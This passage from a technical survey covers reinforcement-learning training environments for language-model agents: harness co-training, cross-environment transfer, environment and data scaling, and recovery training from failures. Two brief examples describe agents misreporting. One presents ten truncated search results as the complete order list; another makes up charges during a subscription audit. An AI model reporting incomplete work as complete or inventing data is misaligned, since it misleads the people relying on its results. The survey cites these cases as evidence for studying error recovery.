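Removing the new tools and hooks lowered the jointly trained model's scores by 4.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 6.9), 7.7 points (5.4 to 10.1) and 4.7 points (2.9 to 6.5). A developer who ships only the model therefore loses a substantial part of the improvement.

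About half of this loss is unrelated to joint training. The model trained in the plain harness also did better with the new tools, by 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points, although it had never used them. Across all three benchmarks, the jointly trained model gained 2.5 points more from the tools than the other model (interval 1.0 to 4.2). That difference is the better estimate of how closely the jointly trained model had adapted to its harness.

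Joint training also did no visible harm in the plain harness, where the two models performed about equally well. But both started from that harness, and the study did not test the jointly trained model in an unrelated harness such as Claude Code, where it might do much worse.

The researchers trained each version only once, so the intervals reflect differences between tasks, not between training runs. The method also requires a stronger model to write the proposed changes and extra attempts to test each one. However, a new model trained from the beginning in the final harness came within 1 point of the original pair on every benchmark, so a developer may not have to repeat the search for each new training run.

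In the same study, all the training tasks came from ten Python projects. Ordinary GRPO in the plain harness still raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, from 19.3% to 24.7%.

### Harnesses tuned to one benchmark

A developer can also improve an agent by changing only its harness, but the harness can likewise become too specialised for the tasks that guided the changes. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a DeepSeek model and a simple harness. It applied Meta-Harness, in which a model searches for better harness code, to 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With the resulting harness, the agent's score rose 2.0 points on those tasks but fell 4.1 points on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from other repositories.

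A new harness can rescue attempts that would have failed and spoil attempts that would have succeeded. If p₀ is the original success rate, r the share of failures that the new harness turns into successes, and q the share of successes that it turns into failures, the change in the score is

$$\Delta=(1-p_0)\,r-p_0\,q$$

The score rises only if q is smaller than r(1 − p₀)/p₀. If an agent succeeds half the time, q has to be smaller than r. If it succeeds 90% of the time, q has to be smaller than a ninth of r, so even a low rate of interference can outweigh a much higher rate of rescue.

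Xia and colleagues designed their own method, TransHarness, to interfere less. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes advice and a condition for when to give it. The advice gives the agent something to check but doesn't prescribe a fix. After a test passes, for instance, the harness may prompt the agent to check whether the tests cover every requirement. The method discards advice that would appear in nearly every attempt or that depends on the details of one task.

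On DeepSWE, TransHarness raised the score from 73.2% to 76.4%. Over three runs, it turned 44 of 91 failures into successes and 33 of 248 successes into failures, a net gain of 11 in 339 attempts. Some results would also change between runs of an unchanged harness, so TransHarness did not cause all 77 changes. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to +8.8 points, so this test does not establish that TransHarness helped. However, it raised the average score in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark tested, which makes a real benefit more likely.

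Two further tests show that such changes can easily lower scores. When the researchers replaced the advice to check something with a fixed correction, the score fell to 65.5%, well below the original harness's score. Harnesses built from 25 or 50 source tasks also scored below the original, while those built from 75 or 100 scored above it.

A harness tuned with one model can help another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and then used it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude solved 73.8% of the tasks, compared with 70.0% in the starting harness, which provided only a command line. On tasks not used to develop the harness, Claude's score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%.

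## Choosing and building training environments

A developer who varies the harness still has to choose the training environments. The same money might buy one detailed copy of a shop or hundreds of simpler simulated services. Researchers disagree about which better prepares an agent for an unfamiliar system.

### Which environment does the least harm elsewhere?

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, looked for the best training environment when nobody knows where the agent will be used. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B in one text environment at a time, then tested it in three others. They call the drop in performance there a "generalization tax". The table covers the version that had some SFT before RL. The last column compares total success in the three other environments before and after RL.

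| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Gain in that environment (points) | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −9% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −14% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −26% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −29% |

Success fell in all 12 combinations of training and test environment. But Xi and colleagues saw scores rise in 15 of their 20 transfers between environments, so the effect of training on other environments also depends on the model and the set-up.

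The Meta team attributes the ranking to how much information each observation contains, measured in characters, and how hard it is to plan a solution, estimated from the length of attempts. ScienceWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both, while WebShop needs little planning and ALFWorld's observations are short. Realism did not explain the results. The agent trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, solved 13.0% of ScienceWorld tasks, while the one trained in ALFWorld solved 10.0%, even though ALFWorld, like ScienceWorld, has the agent find and use objects in rooms.

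The amount the agent learned in ALFWorld does not seem to fully explain why training there did the most harm. When the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, it gained 68 points in Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld. Its total success elsewhere was 18% below the starting point, compared with 29% below for the ALFWorld agent.

Four environments are very weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers call their findings indicative. Neither property ranks the four environments in the same order as the losses (the rank correlations are 0.4 and 0.6), and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. The planning measure is also doubtful because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it partly measures how often the model fails. If the model succeeded as often in these attempts as in the main tests, a successful attempt took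 about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 in ALFWorld, which reverses their order in the table.

### Irrelevant text in the observations

The experiment with irrelevant text, whose WebShop result appeared earlier, is more informative because it changes one of the properties. Liu and colleagues added the text in half of the training attempts and did not change the tasks, actions or rewards. In ALFWorld, the agent might read that there was a rusty pan near the sink. They added advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop pages, and objects outside the reachable area to Sokoban boards.

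| Trained in | Change elsewhere, original text | Change elsewhere, with added text | Improvement from added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | −26% | −2% | 33.4% |
| ALFWorld | −29% | −24% | 7.0% |
| Sokoban | −14% | −9% | 5.7% |

The added text reduced the harm in all three cases and changed gains in the training environment by at most four points. A developer who already has an environment can add such text with little extra work. Too little text had no clear effect and too much made the tasks hard to learn, so the researchers suggest adding more until success in the training environment starts to fall.

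The results don't fully fit the explanation that short observations were the problem. If they were, the added text should have helped most in ALFWorld, but it helped most in WebShop, where pages were already almost twice as long as ALFWorld's observations. The added text may work by making observations less predictable, so that the agent can't rely on fixed patterns in them.

### Warm-up data and written reasoning

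The same study compared models with and without the preliminary SFT, which used trajectories from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop but not from Sokoban. The SFT helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. It limited the loss in ALFWorld, as described earlier, and cut the relative fall in WebShop success after RL in Sokoban from 56% to 11%. The ALFWorld and WebShop trajectories came from the model itself and included its failures, so even unsuccessful practice may help preserve a skill.

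When RL in WebShop followed the SFT warm-up, which left out Sokoban, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Without the warm-up, it rose slightly, from 12.5% to 12.8%. A developer who knows some of the systems an agent will work in should therefore include trajectories from all of those systems in any SFT before RL, and should test the agent on at least one system that the SFT data doesn't cover.

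The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action, and this also helped them in unfamiliar environments. When the researchers turned reasoning off, agents trained in WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld had 22% to 36% lower total success in the other environments. (These figures come from the paper's table of scores, because the paper prints declines of more than 200%, which are impossible for a success rate.) The agent trained in ALFWorld solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. But the Sokoban agent gained 61 points in its own game without reasoning and only 36 with it, so a developer who tested it only on Sokoban would have turned reasoning off.

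But the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of the difference may come from the help that reasoning gives on any unfamiliar task, regardless of training. The untrained model's scores without reasoning would show how much.

### Corecraft, one detailed company

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, concentrate on a single environment, Corecraft, which simulates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, which an agent works with through 23 tools. The records are connected, so one question about a return may involve an order, a product, a warranty and a current promotion.

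Corecraft also reproduces some awkward features of business software. For example, its search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders in November, it received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. Like the furniture shop's empty reply, this one looks normal, and the agent has to notice that orders are missing.

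Experts wrote a list of checkable criteria for each Corecraft task. During training, a language model judged the agent's final answer, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. In tests, an attempt passed only if it met all of them. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. One epoch of training raised the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%.

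The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments. In a later, undated report, Surge AI describes training Qwen3.5-122B with SFT and then RL in another of its collections of environments, which covers office documents, calendars, file systems and other common tools. The table shows both runs. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, τ²-Bench is the successor to τ-bench, and BFCL tests whether a model writes correct tool calls.

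| Test | GLM 4.6, trained in Corecraft | Qwen3.5-122B, trained in the later collection |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training collection | +11.4 points | +17.3 points |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% → 25.6% (+6.8) | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 68.7% → 76.1% (+7.4, retail only) | +5.3 |
| BFCL | 91.0% → 95.5% (+4.5, parallel calls) | +3.5 (version 4) |

Both models improved on all the external tests, so training in one company or one collection does not have to make an agent worse elsewhere. However, some tests were more similar to the training than others. τ²-Bench Retail is customer support for a shop, which Corecraft also simulates, so the 7.4-point gain is encouraging for moving the refund agent from shoes to furniture but is little evidence about moving it to a clinic. Toolathlon is a much better test of the Corecraft model because it includes tasks far from customer support, such as managing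 servers and grading coursework. The share of Toolathlon tasks that the model solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

Toolathlon is a weaker test of the second model. Surge says that its training collection, "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", doesn't include the benchmark's tasks, but the collection's name and tools suggest that it closely resembles the benchmark. A gain on Toolathlon may therefore be closer to success on new tasks in a familiar kind of environment than in an unfamiliar one.

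Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to realistic workflows, varied tasks and the experts' criteria. They did not test any of these explanations, which would require training a second model on the same number of tasks in a simpler or less realistic environment. They leave that comparison and tests of other base models to future work. The trained model also took 33 turns per Toolathlon task instead of 28, so part of the improvement may come from greater persistence, which a model might learn equally well in a cheaper environment.

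In the later report, Qwen3.5-122B earned a reward in at least one of four attempts on only 16.8% of training tasks when an attempt had to be fully correct, but on 82.7% when each criterion counted separately. An agent that almost always scores zero learns very little from RL, even in an expensive environment, so part of the budget should go to the grader.

### CodeGym: tools made from programming puzzles

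At the other extreme, CodeGym has thousands of small artificial environments. Du, Gong and colleagues built them from programming puzzles that came with solutions (*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, 2026). A language model split each solution into small functions and turned them into tools. The agent has to solve the puzzle by calling these tools, without writing any code.

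One puzzle asks for the number closest to K in a sorted list, which a programmer would solve by writing a short search function. CodeGym hides the list, so the agent has to use tools instead. It calls `observe` and learns that the list has five entries and K is 8. It then calls `look_up_pos` to read one entry at a time, finds 9 at one position and 5 at another, and submits 9 with `done`. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

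A language model makes mistakes when it builds environments, so the researchers checked each one. They had a model write ten programs that try to solve the task with the available tools, and kept the environment only if at least one program passed every test. They then removed environments with fewer than four tools, as well as tasks that needed fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls and tasks that Qwen2.5-32B solved more than once in four attempts. This left about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks.

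The table shows results for four Qwen2.5 models before and after GRPO in CodeGym. The average also includes τ²-Bench and two tests of reasoning.

| Model | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | ALFWorld | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.5 → 7.6 | 12.8 → 17.3 | 43.6 → 51.3 | 24.2 → 27.0 |
| 14B | 32.0 → 39.2 | 17.6 → 21.3 | 59.2 → 72.8 | 35.9 → 40.5 |
| 32B | 41.4 → 54.4 | 26.8 → 31.2 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 42.3 → 49.6 |
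| 72B | 49.2 → 57.0 | 25.2 → 31.2 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 46.2 → 50.3 |

None of CodeGym's training tasks involved customers, refunds or flights, yet every model got better at serving τ-bench's simulated customers. The 32B model gained 13 points on the retail tasks, more than the GLM model gained on τ²-Bench Retail after training in a realistic shop. This shows that an agent can improve at retail support without practising anything that resembles it, though not that CodeGym is the better environment, because the benchmarks and models differ. The researchers noticed that trained agents more often planned several steps ahead before acting, which is useful in many environments.

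Du and colleagues conclude that RL transfers better than SFT, but their results show only a small advantage when the SFT data comes from a stronger model. SFT on 10,000 successful trajectories from such a model raised the 32B model's average from 42.3 to 47.9, compared with 49.6 for RL. SFT on correct but mechanical solutions, taken from the checking programs, lowered the average to 41.3. A developer with access to a strong teacher model could get most of RL's benefit from far fewer attempts.

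The filters were also worth using. Without them, the 32B model averaged 46.2, so they account for almost half of its gain. The study shows that a large artificial collection can work, but because it did not vary the number of environments, it does not show that a developer needs 13,000.

### From ten environments to thousands

Two studies varied the number of training environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that generates small applications, each with its own database and tools. Training in 10 of these environments made the agent much worse on outside benchmarks. Training in 100 brought substantial gains, and 526 brought more. In *Agent-World* (2026), which used a different system, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments, and about half of the total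 came from a single test of web search.

Adding environments normally adds tasks too, so these curves don't isolate the effect of variety. *Agent World Model*'s full collection has 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. If its smaller sets had the same ratio of tasks to environments, the agent trained in 10 environments saw only about 100 tasks, and the damage may have come from repeating those tasks too often. A fair test would give the 10 environments as many tasks as the 526 environments had.

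Reports of "environment scaling" may refer to adding tasks rather than environments. *Marathoner* (2026), a report on an agent for very long tasks, describes steady improvement from "environment scaling", but the increase, from 1,000 to 8,000, was in the number of RL tasks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that gains from adding environments flatten quickly unless the environments also differ from one another.

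Large developers have nevertheless moved to thousands of environments. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model in more than 10,000 environments, according to its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). Software wrote over 60 tools for each of more than 20 subject areas, with matching databases, and mapped which tools depend on the results of others. For each environment, the software picked a chain of connected tools, filled the databases so that the chain would work, and wrote a task that the chain could solve, so every task had a known solution. The model scored 88.2% on τ²-Bench, but this reflects its entire training, so it doesn't show how much the environments contributed.

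### The argument for varied rules

An agent may learn no more from a thousand environments than from one if they differ only in product names or page text. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper centred on this point. It defines an environment by its rules: the possible states, the available actions, the effects of those actions, what the agent observes, and the signals it receives, such as rewards or test results. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting state and a check for success without changing the rules.

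By this definition, a thousand new refund requests at the shoe shop are a thousand tasks in one environment. More attempts at the same requests only add trajectories. The furniture shop is a new environment because its calls and replies follow different rules.

The definition also deals with superficial differences. Let z be the record of observations, actions and signals over H steps. The distance between environments E and E′ is

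$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\big(P(z\mid\pi,E),\,P(z\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

where Π is a set of test policies and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The distance is therefore the largest difference that any of the test policies can bring out. If it is zero, the two environments count as one for the agent, even if their code has nothing in common. Two shops that store their orders in different databases but give identical replies add no variety.

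The argument is that an agent trained on one fixed set of rules never has to work out what the rules are. With many sets, a memorised routine sometimes fails, so the agent has to learn from the replies. In the OpenAgent tests, for example, both trained models kept making calls in the order they had learned after the tools' order had changed.

Zhang and colleagues answer three objections. Some developers would rather improve existing environments, since faulty rewards ruin both training and tests. Others point out that many agents work in one stable system, where more tasks are enough. Zhang and colleagues largely accept these two points and limit their claim to agents that must cope with changed rules. A third group doubts that synthetic environments prepare agents for real platforms. Zhang and colleagues reply that only artificial environments let a developer change one rule at a time, which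 is true but doesn't show that the resulting skills transfer.

The paper shows mathematically that performance in one environment generally differs from average performance across many, so training for one environment does not necessarily improve the average. It contains no training experiment, so it can't show how much adding a new set of rules helps compared with adding, say, a hundred new tasks.

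### Worlds, variants, tasks and attempts

That comparison is the subject of a study by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters while increasing one ingredient at a time. They define the loss L as −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fit the curve

$$L(D)=K D^{-\alpha}+L_\infty$$

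where D is the amount of the ingredient, L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount, and K is a constant. A higher α means that adding more of the ingredient helps more. Each doubling multiplies the removable part of the loss, L − L∞, by 2^(−α).

They distinguish a new world (such as another repository, app or website) from a structural variant of the same world (such as one with different tools or a different format for test results). The last column of the table applies their exponents to a hypothetical agent that succeeds 30% of the time and could reach at most 55%.

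| What doubles | α | Cut in removable loss | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 35% |
| Structural variants | 0.28 | 18% | 33% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% | 33% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 31% |

Adding new worlds (in coding, new repositories) helped most, and the researchers checked this without relying on the fitted curve. They compared agents trained for the same amount on 64 coding environments. The agent trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unseen repositories, while the agent trained on 8 variants of each of 8 repositories solved 26.1%. This is close to the experiment that the larger studies of coding data lack, although it covers only a handful of repositories.

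Changing only the random seed or starting state within the same structure had almost no effect, with an α of 0.07. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that superficial variety doesn't count. How much extra tasks helped also depended on the number of environments. With few environments, they brought almost no improvement, so a developer who keeps writing new refund requests for one shop may soon be wasting money.

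Repeated attempts still matter on hard tasks, as Pu and colleagues' AppWorld results showed, but they probably add little once most GRPO groups contain both successes and failures.

He and colleagues also measured how well synthetic material replaces real material. In an equal mixture, a synthetic environment was worth about 0.71 of a real one, a synthetic task 0.54 and a synthetic trajectory 0.34. Too much synthetic material reduced success, which fell 5% below the level for real material alone at about 9 synthetic environments per real one, 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task, and 1.4 synthetic trajectories per real one. The researchers suggest that generated environments are the best substitutes because their code has to run, which exposes many mistakes, whereas trajectories sampled from a model repeat the model's errors.

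Realism therefore has measurable value, but a synthetic substitute can keep most of it. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B improved more on external mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The synthetic set was more varied, so variety may have outweighed realism in this case.

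### When a larger pool gets in the way

More variety can also hurt performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images, using environments from a pool of 200 kinds. With the total amount of training fixed, scores rose and fell as they added more kinds.

They then made text versions of the same environments. On average, a single model trained on the text mixture did 1.3% worse than separate models each trained in one environment. With images, it did 10.7% worse. Updates that helped in one environment pointed in the opposite direction from those that helped in another more often with images than with text. For agents that read text, such as the refund agent, this conflict seems small.

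The remedy is to choose environments that complement each other. The researchers had GPT-5 break trajectories into skills, such as identifying a target's position, and recorded which skills each environment required. A program then built up a set S, at each step adding the environment e with the highest

$$\text{Gain}(e\mid S)=\lambda_1\,\text{NewCoverage}-\lambda_2\,\text{Redundancy}-\lambda_3\,\text{Conflict}$$

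where the three λ values are weights. An environment scores well if it requires skills that S lacks. It loses points for resembling an environment already in S, or for producing opposing updates. The program chose 30 of the 200 environments, and training on these gave better results than training on all of them. A developer can apply the same idea by hand. Of ten shops where the agent looks up an order and issues a refund, two are probably enough, and the rest of the budget could go to shops with exchanges, partial shipments or approval by a manager.

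### Spending a limited budget

For the refund agent's developer, this evidence suggests the following order of work.

1. Decide where the agent will be used. If it will serve one known shop, copy that shop and make variants of it with changed names, replies and order of calls. Zhang and colleagues recommend such variants even for a fixed destination, and SERA's results in single repositories also favour training on the target itself. The remaining steps matter most if the destination is unknown.

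2. Set aside at least two environments for testing, one close to the training shops and one quite different, such as the clinic. Measure the untrained model in both.

3. Run the untrained model several times on a sample of tasks from each candidate environment. Discard or repair environments where it nearly always succeeds or nearly always scores zero. Partial credit can rescue hard tasks, but only if the grader is reliable.

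4. Buy or build different worlds before adding variants of one world. If generated environments are good enough, aim for about a hundred, because ten did harm in *Agent World Model* and the gains in *Agent-World* slowed after 500. Check each one with a program that solves its tasks, as CodeGym does.

5. Fill these environments with tasks, and increase the attempts per task only until most groups have mixed results. Add irrelevant text to some observations and keep written reasoning on.

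6. Train a small pilot on each of two or three mixtures and compare them in the held-out environments. Keep the mixture that does best there, even if another has a higher training score.

Prices can change this order. He and colleagues found structural variants and tasks about equally useful, but a variant cost about $4.10 to generate and a task cost $0.18, so tasks were the better purchase. New worlds were the best purchase up to a full cost of roughly $40 each, the price of about 220 generated tasks. A human-built world costs far more than $40, but human-built tasks also cost more than generated ones. Barber and Denain heard industry prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which would put 220 tasks at $44,000 to $440,000. They give a figure of $300,000 for a replica of Slack, which is within that range, so neither worlds nor tasks are clearly the better purchase at those prices.

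With very little compute, how the budget is divided hardly matters. He et al. compared their recommended division with one that put nearly everything into repeated attempts. With a 4B model, the two scored within about a point of each other at up to four times the compute of a basic run. At 32 times, the recommended division reached 51.3% and the other 42.9%. A developer with only enough compute for a short run should put more effort into working graders and a sound test than into finding the ideal mixture.

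### From small models to frontier ones

Most of the controlled comparisons used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion. Within this range, larger models usually benefited from varied environments at least as much as smaller ones. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) trains agents on 100 generated environments and reports gains on command-line tasks of 6.8 points for a 4B model, 7.2 for 9B, 8.1 for 27B and 9.2 for 35B. The exponents in the study by He and colleagues also rose slightly between 4B and 14B.

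These gains may shrink for stronger models. In CodeGym, the 72B model gained 4.1 points on average and the 32B model gained 7.3, though the 72B model had half as many training steps. The 72B model also started at 80.4% in ALFWorld, which left less room to improve. Frontier models have probably already trained in many environments, so they may learn nothing new from a hundred simple applications. Some of what small models learn is also basic, such as not repeating a failed call, as the Hybrid-Gym results showed for coding agents.

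Evidence from larger models is encouraging but lacks comparable controls. Surge's models of 122 and 357 billion parameters improved on outside tests, so transfer still occurs at that size, but neither run compared training on one environment with training on many. Meituan trained a much larger model on thousands of environments but published no comparison with fewer.

Prioritizing new worlds, then extra tasks, then repeated attempts is a reasonable starting point for a larger model, since this broad order held in all 21 of He and colleagues' combinations of model, algorithm and subject (with worlds and variants counted together). The exact numbers are a poor guide because He and colleagues stand by only the order of their exponents, not the values, and thresholds such as 100 environments or $40 per world come from particular models and tests. The developer of a frontier agent should expect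 easy environments to lose their value first, and repeat the third step above with the new model before paying for more environments.

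## Training on replayed failures

An agent that learns only from recordings of refunds that went smoothly gets no practice in correcting its own mistakes, such as issuing a refund twice, no matter how varied its environments are. Developers can provide this practice by saving an agent's failed attempts and training on them.

### Why small errors can multiply

Ross and colleagues put numbers on this problem for systems that copy an expert. Suppose a system picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert reaches. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let π* be the expert's policy. Then

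$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, at worst, make every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of 1%, that worst case produces an average of about 7 wrong actions over 40 steps and about 25 over 80. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the average over 40 steps would be 0.4.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act while the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. After each round, the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. The main part of the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

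The total harm from mistakes therefore grows in proportion to T only if the expert can repair them easily. A coding agent's bad edit is usually easy to reverse, so u is small. If an agent issues a refund twice and the customer has already spent the money, even a perfect expert may be unable to show how to recover fully.

Later theory weakens the case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the performance gap between the imitator and the expert can grow only in proportion to T, even without further help from the expert. Their result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, one model that covers all the steps, and the logarithmic loss used in SFT. It also assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the environment stays the same. Neither assumption is safe when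 a small agent copies a much larger one and then moves to another shop. Foster and colleagues think that querying the expert probably helps in practice, so the value of replay has to be measured in experiments.

### Four ways to reuse a failure

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two classic ways to reuse old experience in RL. Hindsight experience replay relabels a failed attempt with the goal it did achieve, so an attempt that refunded the wrong order becomes an example of how to refund that order. Prioritised experience replay favours experiences whose results differed most from what the agent predicted.

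For language-model agents, "training on failures" can mean any of four practices.

| Practice | Refund agent | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the failed state | After a double refund, a stronger model takes over and corrects the balance | The correction |
| Retry the task with help | The request starts again from clean records, with advice to check the balance first | The successful second attempt |
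| Make new tasks | Software writes new requests in which double refunds are likely | Attempts at the new requests |
| Reuse old attempts | An RL update includes attempts from earlier in training | The stored attempts |

Only continuing from the failed state gives direct practice in repairing damage. A successful retry may contain no damage at all.

A higher score after any of these may come from a test environment that resembles the training environment, or from a stronger teacher whose ordinary demonstrations could have worked just as well. The agent may also have learned to make some of the errors it was shown, which would reduce the benefit.

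### ReTerm: a teacher takes over

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to continue from its own failures in a Linux terminal. They preferred these to artificially injected faults, which may not resemble the errors an agent makes. They prepared the data in four steps.

1. The untrained model attempts each task several times in a virtual machine. At the end of each attempt, software saves a snapshot of the machine before the grader runs, so that the grader's own changes don't enter the snapshot. The researchers keep only the failures.
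2. Software restores a snapshot, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carries on from there. It can read the task and the failed history. It knows that the attempt failed but gets no details from the hidden tests. Its instructions are to inspect what the attempt left behind, reread the requirements, find the cause and decide what to keep, repair or discard.
3. Filters remove continuations that fail the tests, contain malformed calls, break a rule of the task or keep repeating an unsuccessful command. About 10,000 remain.
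4. The student trains on the teacher's part alone.

The loss for the last step is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\in A(y)}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,h_f,r,y_{<t})\right]$$

where x is the task, h_f the failed history, r a short message about the failure and y the teacher's continuation. A(y) marks the tokens that the teacher wrote. The student can read the failed commands and their output, but nothing in the loss rewards it for producing those commands. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) treats failed tool calls in the same way. It also warns against deleting every repeated call, because reading a record again after a change can reveal something new.

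A second stage uses RL, because the agent's typical failures change as it improves. Whenever a group of attempts at an ordinary task includes a failure, software saves one failed state as a recovery task. These tasks go into a queue, which supplies the newest first and drops the oldest when it is full. Each update uses eight groups of ordinary attempts and two groups that start from saved failures, with 16 attempts per group. GRPO compares attempts from a failed state only with others from the same state, so it doesn't penalise them for starting in a worse position.

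On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model solved 20.2% before training, 25.8% after SFT, and 34.8% after SFT followed by the recovery version of GRPO. With ordinary GRPO instead of the recovery version, it solved 28.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the full method raised the model's score from 45.2% to 58.4%.

The improvement from SFT could come entirely from the teacher, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions from a clean start. The recovery version's lead over ordinary GRPO is better evidence, since the RL stage uses no teacher, but that lead is only about six tasks. The final model also rose from 73.3% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam with no environment to repair, so the training must have improved other abilities besides recovery.

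The benchmark tasks were new, but they ran in the same kind of system as the training tasks. Changing the harness was a harder test, and the gain on Terminal-Bench fell from 14.6 points in the training harness to 12.4 in OpenHands, 10.1 in Terminus-2 and 6.7 in mini-swe-agent.

Xie and colleagues also sorted errors into five types and measured how often each model recovered. Their model recovered from all five types more often than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, but at most 32% of the time for any type other than mistakes in using commands. These rates cover only attempts that contained an error, so they don't show whether training made errors more common. During training, the model also gets a message that its previous attempt failed, whereas a working agent has to notice the problem itself.

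Other methods bring the teacher in earlier. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher actions within an attempt and trains the student on the teacher's choices. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) also builds trajectories partly from the student's own actions.

The best point to take over a failed attempt may be well before its end. In *ToolAnchor* (2026), strong models guessed where a failed search had gone wrong and rewrote the agent's reasoning and action at that point. Runs that resumed from the rewritten step succeeded more often than runs that resumed from the original one. But if the takeover comes early enough to prevent the damage, the agent gets no practice repairing it.

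### OS-RecoveryTrain: errors that surface late

Many errors stay hidden for a long time. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to audit subscriptions on a desktop computer. At step 14, it skipped the real payment profiles and made up charges. These charges went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft of an online post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

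The researchers collected 619 failures by six models on MyPCBench, a set of 184 long tasks in everyday desktop apps. They returned each model to its own failed attempts between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive error, without mentioning the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 15 of 51 failures when it resumed right after the error, and from none of 7 when it resumed 25 steps later. No model recovered from any of the 180 failures tested at 25 steps. The harness kept only the latest 20 screenshots, so by then the agent could no longer see where the error began.

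Finding the error was a large part of the difficulty. The three strongest models together recovered from 18.0% of failures unaided, 24.3% when told that an error existed, and still only 36.8% when told where it was. In 67% of runs where a failure had spread across apps, unaided agents never returned to the app where it began.

The researchers built OS-RecoveryTrain from a different desktop benchmark, OSWorld. Software joined OSWorld tasks into 477 longer workflows in which each task uses the result of the one before. Because the correct value at each step is known, software can locate the decisive error in a failed attempt. It then removes unrelated earlier mistakes, replays the attempt up to a chosen point and has Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from there.

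If the model can't repair the damage, it gets more specific hints. The researchers use a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, only when all of these attempts fail. They then delete the hints and train on the successful continuations, 78.4% of which came from the Qwen model itself.

| Training data | MyPCBench success from a clean start | Recovery from own failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.35% |
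| Clean demonstrations with the same number of tokens | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| OS-RecoveryTrain | 24.5% | 10.33% |

The ReTerm study lacks this comparison. Clean demonstrations made the agent somewhat better at its tasks but no better at recovery, so the amount of training text can't explain the result. The teacher may still have contributed more than its 21.6% share of the data suggests, because it supplied the repairs that the Qwen model couldn't make.

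The agent's higher success from a clean start also suggests that it did not learn to copy the mistakes in its training histories, which would probably have made it do worse on fresh tasks. Success also rose from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a set of long web tasks, so the improvement was not limited to the training workflows. However, all of these tests involve operating a computer through its screen.

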